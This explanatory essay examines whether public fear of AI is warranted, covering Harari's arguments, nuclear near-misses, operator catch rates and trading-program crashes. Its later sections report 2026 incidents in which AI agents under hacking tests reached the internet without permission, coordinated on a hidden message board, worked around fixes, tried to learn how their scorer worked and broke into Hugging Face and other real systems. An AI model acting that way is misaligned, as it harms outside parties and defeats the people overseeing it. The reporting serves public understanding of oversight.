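# Public fear of AI as an obstacle or a warning

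## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to take human thought, such as writing, translating or programming. Many people fear that it will take their jobs, help criminals or make war easier, and some fear that it will escape human control and wipe out humanity. Some technologists think this fear is mistaken and slows down a useful technology. Others think it is reasonable caution about a technology that could cause very large accidents.

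Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity go back years, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* notes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the danger, *Superintelligence* (2014). In September 2026 the warnings split the heads of the largest AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed, as did Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to a round-up in the Financial Express.

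Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the chips that much of the AI industry runs on. In an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called scaring people about AI "irresponsible".

Huang calls concerns about AI safety legitimate, Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, and he wants companies to put engineers to work on them. He thinks that better containment and monitoring would have prevented the incidents so far, and that existing law on product liability and unauthorized entry already covers the damage. He objects to forecasts of extinction that have no research behind them, because he thinks the fear they spread does harm. In an interview summarized in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he argued that this fear may put young people off college if they expect AI to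 take the jobs. It also drives away investment that would make AI systems safer, according to his remarks in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*.

The case for fear begins with an incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for software developers, although nobody had asked them to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that this is little reassurance, because a more capable group that behaved the same way could do catastrophic damage, and because capabilities are rising faster now that AI helps to build its successors. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On this view, anyone who waits for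 a disaster before becoming afraid has waited too long. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, concludes, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

Other critics think that people have good reason to fear AI but that the September argument directed this fear at the wrong target. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the data centers and war machines that already exist. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, also in The Nation, makes the same complaint, citing 2024 reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. By his account, the tool worked as its users wanted. The article argues that talk about machines out of control helps people avoid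 thinking about the ones people do control.

These critics make two claims that need separate support: AI does harm now, and talk of catastrophe draws attention away from that harm. Records can establish the first. The second is a guess about how attention works, and it could be wrong, since people may be able to worry about both. The distinction between distant and present danger has also become less clear since July, because AI systems have already carried out an attack that nobody ordered, which looks like the distant kind of danger.

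All sides question one another's motives. Huang suspects that people who warn about AI have "ulterior reasons". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Huang's company, Nvidia, was worth $5.3 trillion at the time of the CBS interview because of demand for AI chips. The suspicion is fair in both directions, so it settles little. It is a reason to check each side's claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

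### Three questions in one argument

Arguments about the fear of AI usually combine three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the fear is in proportion to it, and what happens when people act on the fear or are talked out of it.

Whether the danger is real depends on which danger is meant. Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and a person can believe in one of these without believing in the others. Huang dismisses the idea that AI will end civilization, but he says he would accept no incidents of hacking by AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. He is stricter on this than Altman, who sides with Amodei on slowing down but has suggested that society might have to put up with "some bad things happening", including major cyberattacks.

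Whether fear of AI is proportionate depends on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. Nobody has measured the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, though he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". Reports of his estimate also differ on what the catastrophe would be. Scribner describes societal collapse, while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes human extinction, a far larger claim.

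Huang rejects the number because he says no research supports it, but his own figure, zero by 2030, needs support too. Hinton replied, in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. That objection applies as much to a confident 0 percent as to a confident 10. Some of the estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, gave more than 10 percent for the next decade, while Huang's zero stops at 2030. The two figures could both be right, though Huang rejects the longer forecast too.

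Hinton also argues that even a fairly small chance of extinction deserves serious attention, because nobody can undo it. If AI had one chance in a hundred of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths. The obvious objection is that the same multiplication lets an invented probability, however tiny, outweigh every ordinary concern. One of the main disagreements is how far to trust the multiplication when the probability is a guess, and more data about AI will not entirely settle it.

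The dispute is also about what fear does. Heeding it can delay progress that would save lives, as Amodei, who wants people to heed it, acknowledges. His father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. Fear can also backfire. An earlier Nature editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments race one another to own it, which helps the technology companies and raises the risk of war. But suppressing fear is harmful too if the danger is real and public pressure is what makes companies careful. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, called the September warnings responsible and the debate that followed them healthy. Huang may think that warnings were once useful. In July he said that they had done their job and that it was time for a different conversation, according to The News International's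 *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026).

A person's answer to one of the three questions need not settle their answers to the others. Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that Huang compared AI to the airline industry, where a focus on safety is essential and passengers still need not worry. An airline's safety engineer would answer yes to the question about danger, because she knows that planes crash and her job is to prevent it. She may also think that frightening passengers does harm, because some of them will drive instead, and driving is more dangerous per mile.

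A fear is warranted if the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to how likely and how bad that danger is. This definition deliberately leaves out what the fear leads to, because a warranted fear can lead to a foolish law, and an exaggerated one can lead a company to fix a fault it would otherwise have ignored.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed. If he is right, fear that makes them more careful also reduces the danger, and the fear will look excessive afterwards. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the people who feared it were wrong, unless one also knows what they did about it.

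### Agents, accidents and misuse

An AI agent is an AI system that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a set of files or the means to run programs, and that takes many steps without a person approving each one. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and then waits. Somebody who wants a cheap flight could tell an agent to find one and book it. The agent searches, reads the results, chooses what to try next and continues until it has a ticket or gives up. The person chose the goal and will see the outcome, but may never look at the steps in between, and the agent may take steps that the person would have forbidden.

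An accident is harm that nobody intended, whether the cause lies in the AI system, its setup or its users. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a firm's customer records. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses AI to cause. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, for surveillance and for research that could have led to biological weapons. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that hackers used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

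Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct a system that is acting against their wishes. When nobody intended it, it is an especially bad kind of accident, because the harm can keep growing after people notice it. The phrase "going rogue", common in news reports, covers much more. Veiga explains it as an agent taking action beyond the task it was asked to perform. An agent could do that without any loss of control if it still stopped when told to.

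Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. A criminal might start an agent that goes on to attack targets he never chose, which would begin as misuse and become an accident. When AI companies talk about misuse, they mostly mean hackers and terrorists, but the definition here depends on intention, not legality, so it also covers an army that deliberately kills with the help of AI, as with Lavender.

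The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. In Amodei's view, whether somebody can misuse a model depends on the safeguards around it and on how developers test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A filter that blocks questions about viruses, for example, does little to stop an agent from breaking into a server to finish its task.

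Some critics dislike the language of agency altogether. The writer Richard Seymour, quoted in The Nation, objects that ascribing human agency to machinery hides the fact that the purposes in any technology are human. This caution is useful because whoever built the agent, set its goal and switched it on is answerable for doing so, though that person did not necessarily choose everything the agent went on to do.

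### Fear and stated worry

The word "fear" can refer to an emotion or to an answer given to a pollster. The emotion is alarm that seizes a person's attention and makes them want to escape the threat or stop it. The Nation cites a poll finding by the data scientist David Shor that 64 percent of American voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. Agreeing with that statement is a cautious judgement, since it says only that AI "could pose a threat". It doesn't show whether the voter had worried about AI, or even thought about it, before being asked.

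Prospect describes an exchange on the BBC programme Newsnight that included both a belief about danger and a reaction to hearing it. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent "not unreasonable", and the stunned presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Huang's complaint about scaring people concerns reactions like hers, and a poll about likelihoods is weak evidence of how common they are. Reassurance might also calm people without changing their estimate of the danger, or change their estimate without calming them.

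Most kinds of evidence bear on only one or two of the three questions. For example, even a large poll can't show that AI is dangerous, nor can a break-in by AI agents show that frightening the public does any good.

| Kind of evidence | Is the danger real? | Is the fear in proportion? | What happens when people heed or suppress the fear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Shows what is possible, not how likely it is | No | No |
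| Incidents | Yes, for kinds of harm that have occurred | Partly: size and frequency so far | No |
| Theories of fear | Indirectly: when fear tends to track danger | Partly: where people tend to over- or underreact | Little |
| Surveys | Weakly, through what experts believe | Partly: how common the worry is | No |
| Experiments on warning and reassuring people | No | No | Yes, for individuals over short periods |
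| Earlier technologies | Only by analogy | Only by analogy | By analogy, but over decades |
| Public statements by AI researchers and companies | Partly: what insiders believe | Weakly | Partly: how companies respond to alarm |
| Laws, delays and other effects of fear so far | No | No | Yes |

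## The argument that AI can operate itself and weapons cannot

One reason people give for fearing AI more than any weapon is that a weapon needs somebody to use it. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Nexus* (2024) is a history of how people have stored and spread information, has made a well-known version of this argument. "Atom bombs could not make decisions," he told a London audience in 2023, adding that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about *Nexus* with Noema magazine's editor, Nathan Gardels, he argued that people who invent a printing press or an atom bomb still decide what to print or which cities to bomb, whereas an AI begins to make such decisions for its inventors.

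In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Harari compared AI to a knife. The owner of an ordinary knife decides whether to cut salad or kill someone with it. Harari called AI a knife that makes this decision by itself and can invent new kinds of knives, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

Harari makes the argument through examples and doesn't list its steps. They are roughly these:

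1. Earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, do only what people decide to do with them.
2. An AI agent can choose and carry out actions without a person directing each of them.
3. Some of these actions could do serious harm that nobody wanted.
4. People cannot foresee all such actions, or be sure of stopping them in time.
5. Therefore AI can do serious harm that nobody decided on, by a route that earlier technologies did not offer.

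Harari's evidence for unwanted harm is social media. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube set their algorithms to keep people on the site longer. By his account, the algorithms came to spread hatred, fear and greed because these worked best, although nobody at the companies had intended it. *AI futures* (2026), a discussion of *Nexus*, gives a smaller example. A lawyer who asks AI for a legal brief may get one that cites nonexistent cases.

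Harari's premise about foresight needs more support than he gives it. He told Gardels that if people could anticipate everything a system would do, it would not be AI. But an unpredictable system need not be dangerous, because the danger depends on how much harm it is able to do. A chess program plays moves that its programmers could not have predicted, but it can do very little harm because it can only make legal chess moves.

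The premise about earlier technologies is too strong, because machines have always been able to cause harm that nobody decided on. A steam boiler, for example, can explode by accident. AI differs because an agent can work around a fix. It chooses actions that bring it closer to its goal, so when someone blocks one route, it may try another, including one that nobody thought to block. A boiler can't respond to a repaired valve in this way. The argument therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that AI can do harm through a series of steps that no person chose and that all serve a goal.

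### What "operate itself" can mean

A machine can operate itself in at least five ways. It can run without an operator, as a central heating system does overnight. It can choose the means to a goal it was given, as a car's navigation system picks a route. It can choose its targets, the people or things it acts on. It can get resources, such as money, computing power or access to other machines. And it can improve itself or build a better successor. A machine can have one of these abilities to a high degree and lack the others.

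| System | Runs without an operator | Chooses means | Chooses targets | Gets resources | Improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | No, it has a crew | No | No | No | No |
| Landmine | Yes, for years | No | No, anything heavy enough sets it off | No | No |
| Homing missile | Yes, after launch | Steers its own course | Usually not, though some types pick from what they detect | No | No |
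| Nuclear warhead | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trading program | Yes | Times and sizes its trades | Picks what to buy and sell, within set rules | Makes money, but cannot spend it freely | Some adjust to new data |
| AI agent | Yes, for many steps | Yes, widely | Often, within its task | Possible, if its tools allow it | Helps to build successors, with people directing much of the work |

A machine's ability to operate itself has little to do with how destructive it is. A landmine needs only a pressure plate to kill someone decades after the army that laid it has left. A nuclear warhead has none of the five abilities, yet it can destroy a city.

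Harari's examples cover several of these abilities. An AI that picks which cities to bomb is choosing targets. The AIs he described at Davos, which would run companies without executives or shareholders, would have resources. An AI that decides which new AIs to develop comes close to improving itself. He is more cautious about the last two, expecting AIs to be able to run a company "soon" and to choose their successors "eventually". Accepting that an agent can book a flight unaided doesn't commit anyone to either forecast. If these forecasts came true, an accident could be worse, because an agent with its own money and computers might keep running after its owner tried to switch it off.

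### The operator as a check

The person who operates a machine also watches what it does. A tank driver who sees a child in the road will brake, even though his orders did not mention children. A machine without an operator lacks this check, so it can do more harm even if it makes mistakes no more often than a machine with one.

If an AI agent does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 tasks, it will do so about 100 times in a million tasks. If an operator reviews each action before it takes effect and stops 99 of every 100 wrongful ones, about one will get through. In general, the expected number that get through is N × p × (1 − c), where N is the number of tasks, p is the chance of a wrongful act in each task, and c is the share of those acts the operator catches.

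| Share of wrongful acts the operator catches | Acts that get through in 1 million runs | Acts that get through in 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 1 | 100 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 5,000 |
| None | 100 | 10,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A fall in the catch rate from 99 to 90 percent lets through ten times as many wrongful acts. Growth in use matters as much. If people use the agent a hundred times more, an operator who still catches 99 percent of wrongful acts lets through as many as would have got through before with no operator.

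A catch rate of 99 percent is also hard to keep up, because 9,999 of every 10,000 runs are fine and people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking. At one minute a run, checking a million runs would take one person about eight years of full-time work. If the checker stopped one harmless run in 100, he would interrupt about 10,000 of them to catch 99 wrongful ones. His employer therefore has reason to let him skim, or to do without a checker.

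Harari described a real dispute of this kind to Gardels, about the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza to pick targets for human forces to attack. One camp says that analysts approved the AI's choices with very little review, because they lacked the time or perhaps the will. The other says that people always checked the evidence thoroughly. Harari was not sure which camp was right and thought that practice had probably varied during the war. Both camps agree that the system had human operators, but they disagree about how many mistakes those operators caught.

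Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, warn that autonomous military systems may be too fast and complex for humans to oversee effectively. Even a careful operator cannot stop an action if he sees it only after it has happened.

Copies of one AI system are more alike than human drivers are, so a message or date that sets off a fault in one copy may set off the same fault in every copy that encounters it. Suppose a million copies each do one task per day. If their mistakes are independent, as the example has so far assumed, about 100 copies go wrong every day, and the number rarely falls below 70 or rises above 130. If they all share one fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on any day, nothing goes wrong on most days, but all million copies go wrong together on the day it appears.

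The average is 100 a day in both cases. But the shared fault would take about 27 years to appear, on average, and until then the system's record would be perfect. When it did appear, operators who caught 99 in 100 wrongful acts would still let 10,000 through, and they would probably catch fewer with a million cases to handle at once. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, because different copies get different tasks. Even so, a clean record is much better evidence against scattered mistakes than against a shared fault.

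### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have always had operators, yet they have come close to causing catastrophe by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used formerly secret American archives to uncover a series of near-accidents. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons got lost and flew into the Russian warning net, and others crashed with their weapons aboard. False warnings of attack came during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were already close to war.

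*Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an accident that is a direct counterexample to the claim that weapons do only what people decide to do with them. In January 1961, a bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. If the sixth had also failed, the bomb could have exploded without anyone deciding to use it.

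False alarms have been more common. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland mistook the moon rising over Norway for dozens of Soviet missiles. In 1979 a technician put a training tape into a working computer at North American air defense headquarters, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a failed computer chip set off two alerts within four days. Each time people looked for further evidence of an attack and found none. In 1960, for instance, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, which made an attack on the United States seem unlikely.

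The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his commanders. The satellite was working properly, so procedure required him to report an attack. He reported a false alarm instead, partly on instinct and partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had set off the alarm.

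Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes several steps between an alarm and a launch, although people often tell the 1983 false alarm as the story of one man who prevented a nuclear war. In peacetime the Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a confirmed alarm, the political and military leaders would have held a conference call and could then have sent a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. The General Staff would then normally have waited until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and in 1983 there would have been none. Podvig adds that the system did technically allow a launch based on a warning alone, so these steps made a mistaken war unlikely but did not rule it out.

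In both versions, people could ask whether the satellite's report made sense, which the satellite could not do. Podvig's version is a better model for checking AI because several people had to agree and they had time to wait for evidence, so the check didn't depend on having the right officer on duty.

Several checks give less protection than they seem to if they can all fail for the same reason. In November 1961 the headquarters of the American bomber force lost contact with the radar in Greenland and the air defense headquarters in Colorado at the same moment. Officers thought it very unlikely that both lines had failed by chance, so they suspected an attack and ordered the alert force to prepare for takeoff. Both lines ran through a single telephone switch, which had failed. Two independent lines that each fail on one day in 1,000 will fail together on about one day in a million, but if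 they share a switch that fails on one day in 1,000, they will fail together that often.

Human checks can fail together too. In 2007 an American crew loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber by mistake. Somebody should have checked for live weapons at several points, but nobody did. The Air Force took 36 hours to realize the weapons were missing. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American base test-launched an Atlas missile over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Arms Control Wonk (2010) suggests that the commander may not have connected the test with the crisis.

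Operators can also be dangerous. Sagan found that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, and that an unstable pilot had deliberately turned on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft. Taking people out of a system removes their mistakes and crimes along with their judgement. In the invented example, an operator who caught 99 of the 100 wrongful acts but committed a harmful act once in every 5,000 runs would add 200 harmful acts, so the agent would be safer without him. Losing the operator is therefore bad only where he prevents more harm than he causes.

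Nuclear weapons need an operator partly because people have insisted on one. The Soviet Union built a backup system that could send launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. Podvig reports that Soviet planners discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but the idea did not have enough support among the leadership and the system never ran that way. Many accounts nonetheless describe it as a "Dead Hand" that would have fired automatically. If the Soviet Union had adopted the automatic mode, its nuclear arsenal could have operated itself without any AI.

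### Whether AI is an agent or a tool

Some critics reject the claim that machines choose anything. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) responds to Harari by name. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, adjusts its own conduct and reflects on it, and that current machines cannot do these things. She also argues that describing AI as a competitor takes agency away from individuals and gives it to machines, or more accurately to the people who design and control them. She prefers to call AI a tool because that keeps people at the center and able to question it.

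Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety* (2017), say that people who fear AI suffer from "sociotechnical blindness", meaning that they look at a program and overlook everyone who builds it, installs it, maintains it and gives its output meaning. A trading program is only lines of code until somebody connects it to a stock exchange, and its trades matter only because people want to make money. Johnson and Verdicchio also think the word "autonomous" misleads people. A program can be autonomous in the sense that its programmer cannot know its exact output in advance, whereas human autonomy is the freedom to decide how to act, which is what makes people morally responsible.

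Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate the confusion with a chess-playing robot imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The robot's only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro reasoned that it would kill to stop a person from unplugging it, and would break into computers and rob banks to pay for computing power and chess books. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand, since somebody would have had to build a machine that could grip a knife and locate a victim's vital organs.

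This is a good answer to the fear of killer robots but a poor one to the fear of AI that breaks into computers. An AI doesn't need a body to do that, and OpenAI's agents did it at Hugging Face. Johnson and Verdicchio would point out that people had given those agents their tools, but nobody had chosen that use of them.

A strict definition of agency doesn't make a system safe. A landmine has no forethought and kills people anyway. The argument requires only that a system can select actions no person selected for it. Johnson and Verdicchio grant this when they describe programs that surprise their creators, and they write that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control". Their warning about the words used to describe AI does count against one of Harari's claims at Davos, that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. An agent might resist a shutdown merely because it could not finish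 its task afterwards, which would be dangerous even without a will.

Calling AI an agent need not excuse anyone from responsibility. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even though the dog chose whom to bite. A company might well try the excuse that "the AI did it". Critics are right to watch for this excuse, and the remedy is to reject it.

### Who decides how much autonomy to grant

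Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in charge of AI. They see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, according to a summary of their paper in the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, according to a critical review, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. If they are right, an agent will have only as much autonomy as somebody gives it. For example, a firm can require a person to approve every payment, or withhold its passwords from the agent.

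In the operator example, this is a forecast that people will keep the catch rate high, and it may well be correct. The Soviet leaders kept people in control of their missiles, even though an automatic system would have had military advantages. But many thousands of firms and governments will decide how much autonomy to give AI, and they may not all decide the same way. If 99 firms pay for operators and one does not, that firm will have lower costs, and the others will feel pressure to copy it.

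Granting an agent autonomy also differs from choosing what it does with that autonomy. An employer who gives an agent a password for one purpose is responsible for handing it over, but his consent to that use does not prevent the agent from finding others.

People may also find it hard to take autonomy back from AI. Harari accepts that somebody could shut down a single malfunctioning system, but he doubts that anyone could switch off AI once armies, hospitals and schools depend on it. He compares this to pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution. Johnson and Verdicchio, who agree with him on little else, also warn that switching machines off will have greater consequences the more people depend on them. A firm's decision to buy its first AI agent may look reversible at the time but no longer be reversible ten years later.

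Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that present methods of controlling AI are good enough. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that shares its title with the critical review, the blogger oliviahelens says the idea that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs is "deeply wrong". Conceptual argument can't settle whether she is right, because that depends on how AI agents behave and how often their operators catch them misbehaving. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they find the usual idea of it incoherent, so their forecast is less reassuring to anyone who expects such a system.

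### Weapons destroy by design

Nuclear weapons are designed to destroy things, unlike most software. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Causing one would still take many hundreds of bombs, he writes in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He thinks claims of a similar danger from AI have no basis in fact and use imagery taken from nuclear war.

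Lewis is right that Harari's comparison is incomplete. Harari asks who makes the decision, but the damage also depends on what the decision-maker can do. A toddler makes his own decisions but can do little damage. Physicists can calculate the blast from a given nuclear bomb, but anyone who claims that AI could do comparable damage has to explain how.

However, a technology's purpose is a poor guide to the damage it can do. An agent can do harm without explosives if it can reach machines that already do dangerous or essential work. Kritski and Almeida note that current AI can greatly help people who want to attack hospitals, banks and power grids. They are writing about misuse, but an agent that reached the same systems by accident could also do great damage. AI could even replace the operator in a nuclear command system. The weapons would be as destructive as before, but a machine would have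 the job of the officer who doubted the satellite warning in 1983.

Harari thinks AI's dangers are harder to picture than nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay about *Nexus*, he writes that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everyone could imagine, while AI creates hundreds, such as new kinds of financial crisis and religious cults led by AI. That difficulty may be a reason for caution, since people prepare badly for what they cannot imagine. It also makes the fear harder to test, because nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster without being able to describe it.

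The threats he describes differ greatly in size. He told Gardels that films about rebelling robots are misleading and that a big robot rebellion is "nowhere in sight". He worries more about "AI bureaucrats" that decide who gets a loan, a job or a place at university. Unfair loan decisions are a serious problem, but unlike nuclear war, they could harm millions of people without killing any of them.

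### How much the argument proves

If Harari's premises hold, the argument shows that AI adds a route to harm, because an agent could do serious damage through steps that no person chose, perhaps with nobody able to stop it. The likelihood of such harm depends on how many agents people run, how often the agents go wrong and how many of their mistakes somebody catches, and Harari's premises don't include these numbers.

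They also leave open how bad the harm would be. Expected damage is the number of wrongful acts that get through multiplied by the average damage per act, and a wrongful act could be anything from a double-booked hotel room to a blackout across a country. For the same reason, the argument cannot show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Although an AI agent can do far more on its own initiative than a warhead can, a warhead can do far more damage once somebody decides to use it.

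## What incidents show about systems acting without direction

Computer programs did large, fast, unintended damage long before AI agents existed. American regulators investigated two cases on the stock market, where ordinary trading software already bought and sold without a person approving each order.

On 6 May 2010 share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and then bounced back. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The SEC and the CFTC, the federal agencies that oversee shares and futures, traced the crash to a single trader. The trader wanted to protect a holding of shares against a fall in the market, so decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows a share index, and used a program to do it. The program was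 set to sell 9 percent of whatever the market had traded in the previous minute, at any price, and it finished within 20 minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* gives these details in its summary of the agencies' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

A rule like that goes wrong in a panic. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If frightened traders push the volume up to 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though the price is collapsing. A person selling by hand would probably have looked at the price and stopped. Compliance Week reported that the agencies' preliminary review found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a typing error. Most of the drop reversed quickly, so the lasting losses fell mainly on people who had sold near the bottom.

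On 1 August 2012, a fault stopped the trading firm Knight Capital's software from registering when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight lost more than $460 million, which it did not recover, and nearly went bankrupt. Investment Executive reported that the faulty code had produced automated email alerts before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, and the SEC (2013) blamed inadequate safeguards.

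Neither program was intelligent. They did so much damage because they were fast and their owners had connected them to a lot of money. Unlike the AI agents that caused the incidents of 2026, both kept following the same rule until it no longer applied or somebody stopped them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave agents 898 exercises, called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it left off safeguards that it applies to its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

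Some of the exercises were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 percent of the exercises they discussed were among those 198. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI safety, supplied investigators. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

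The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because the agents had already figured out how to produce the flags and expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

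OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also stored material in somebody's account at another company and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Separately, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

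Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and a day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI then told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of the problem. In late May a team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar behavior in ExploitGym, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken control of it.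 The people leading the response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. They closed the routes they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

In the earlier example of an operator who catches 99 of every 100 wrongful acts, every act noticed was also stopped. At OpenAI, people noticed several wrongful acts and let the work continue, so they stopped far fewer than the number of alerts would suggest.

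By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and found a new way onto the internet. This is direct evidence that an agent, unlike a boiler, can work around a repair. These were new agents in new runs, but many of them used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was operating.

The misconduct also spread from agent to agent, which the earlier comparison of scattered mistakes with a single shared fault leaves out. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board, but the great majority of those active on it on 11 July took part in the attack. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some others read the board, described the attack as unethical and left. Testing one agent alone would have revealed little of this.

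### Three break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. In six of them, the earliest in April, a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. The connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran these tests with it, had misunderstood each other.

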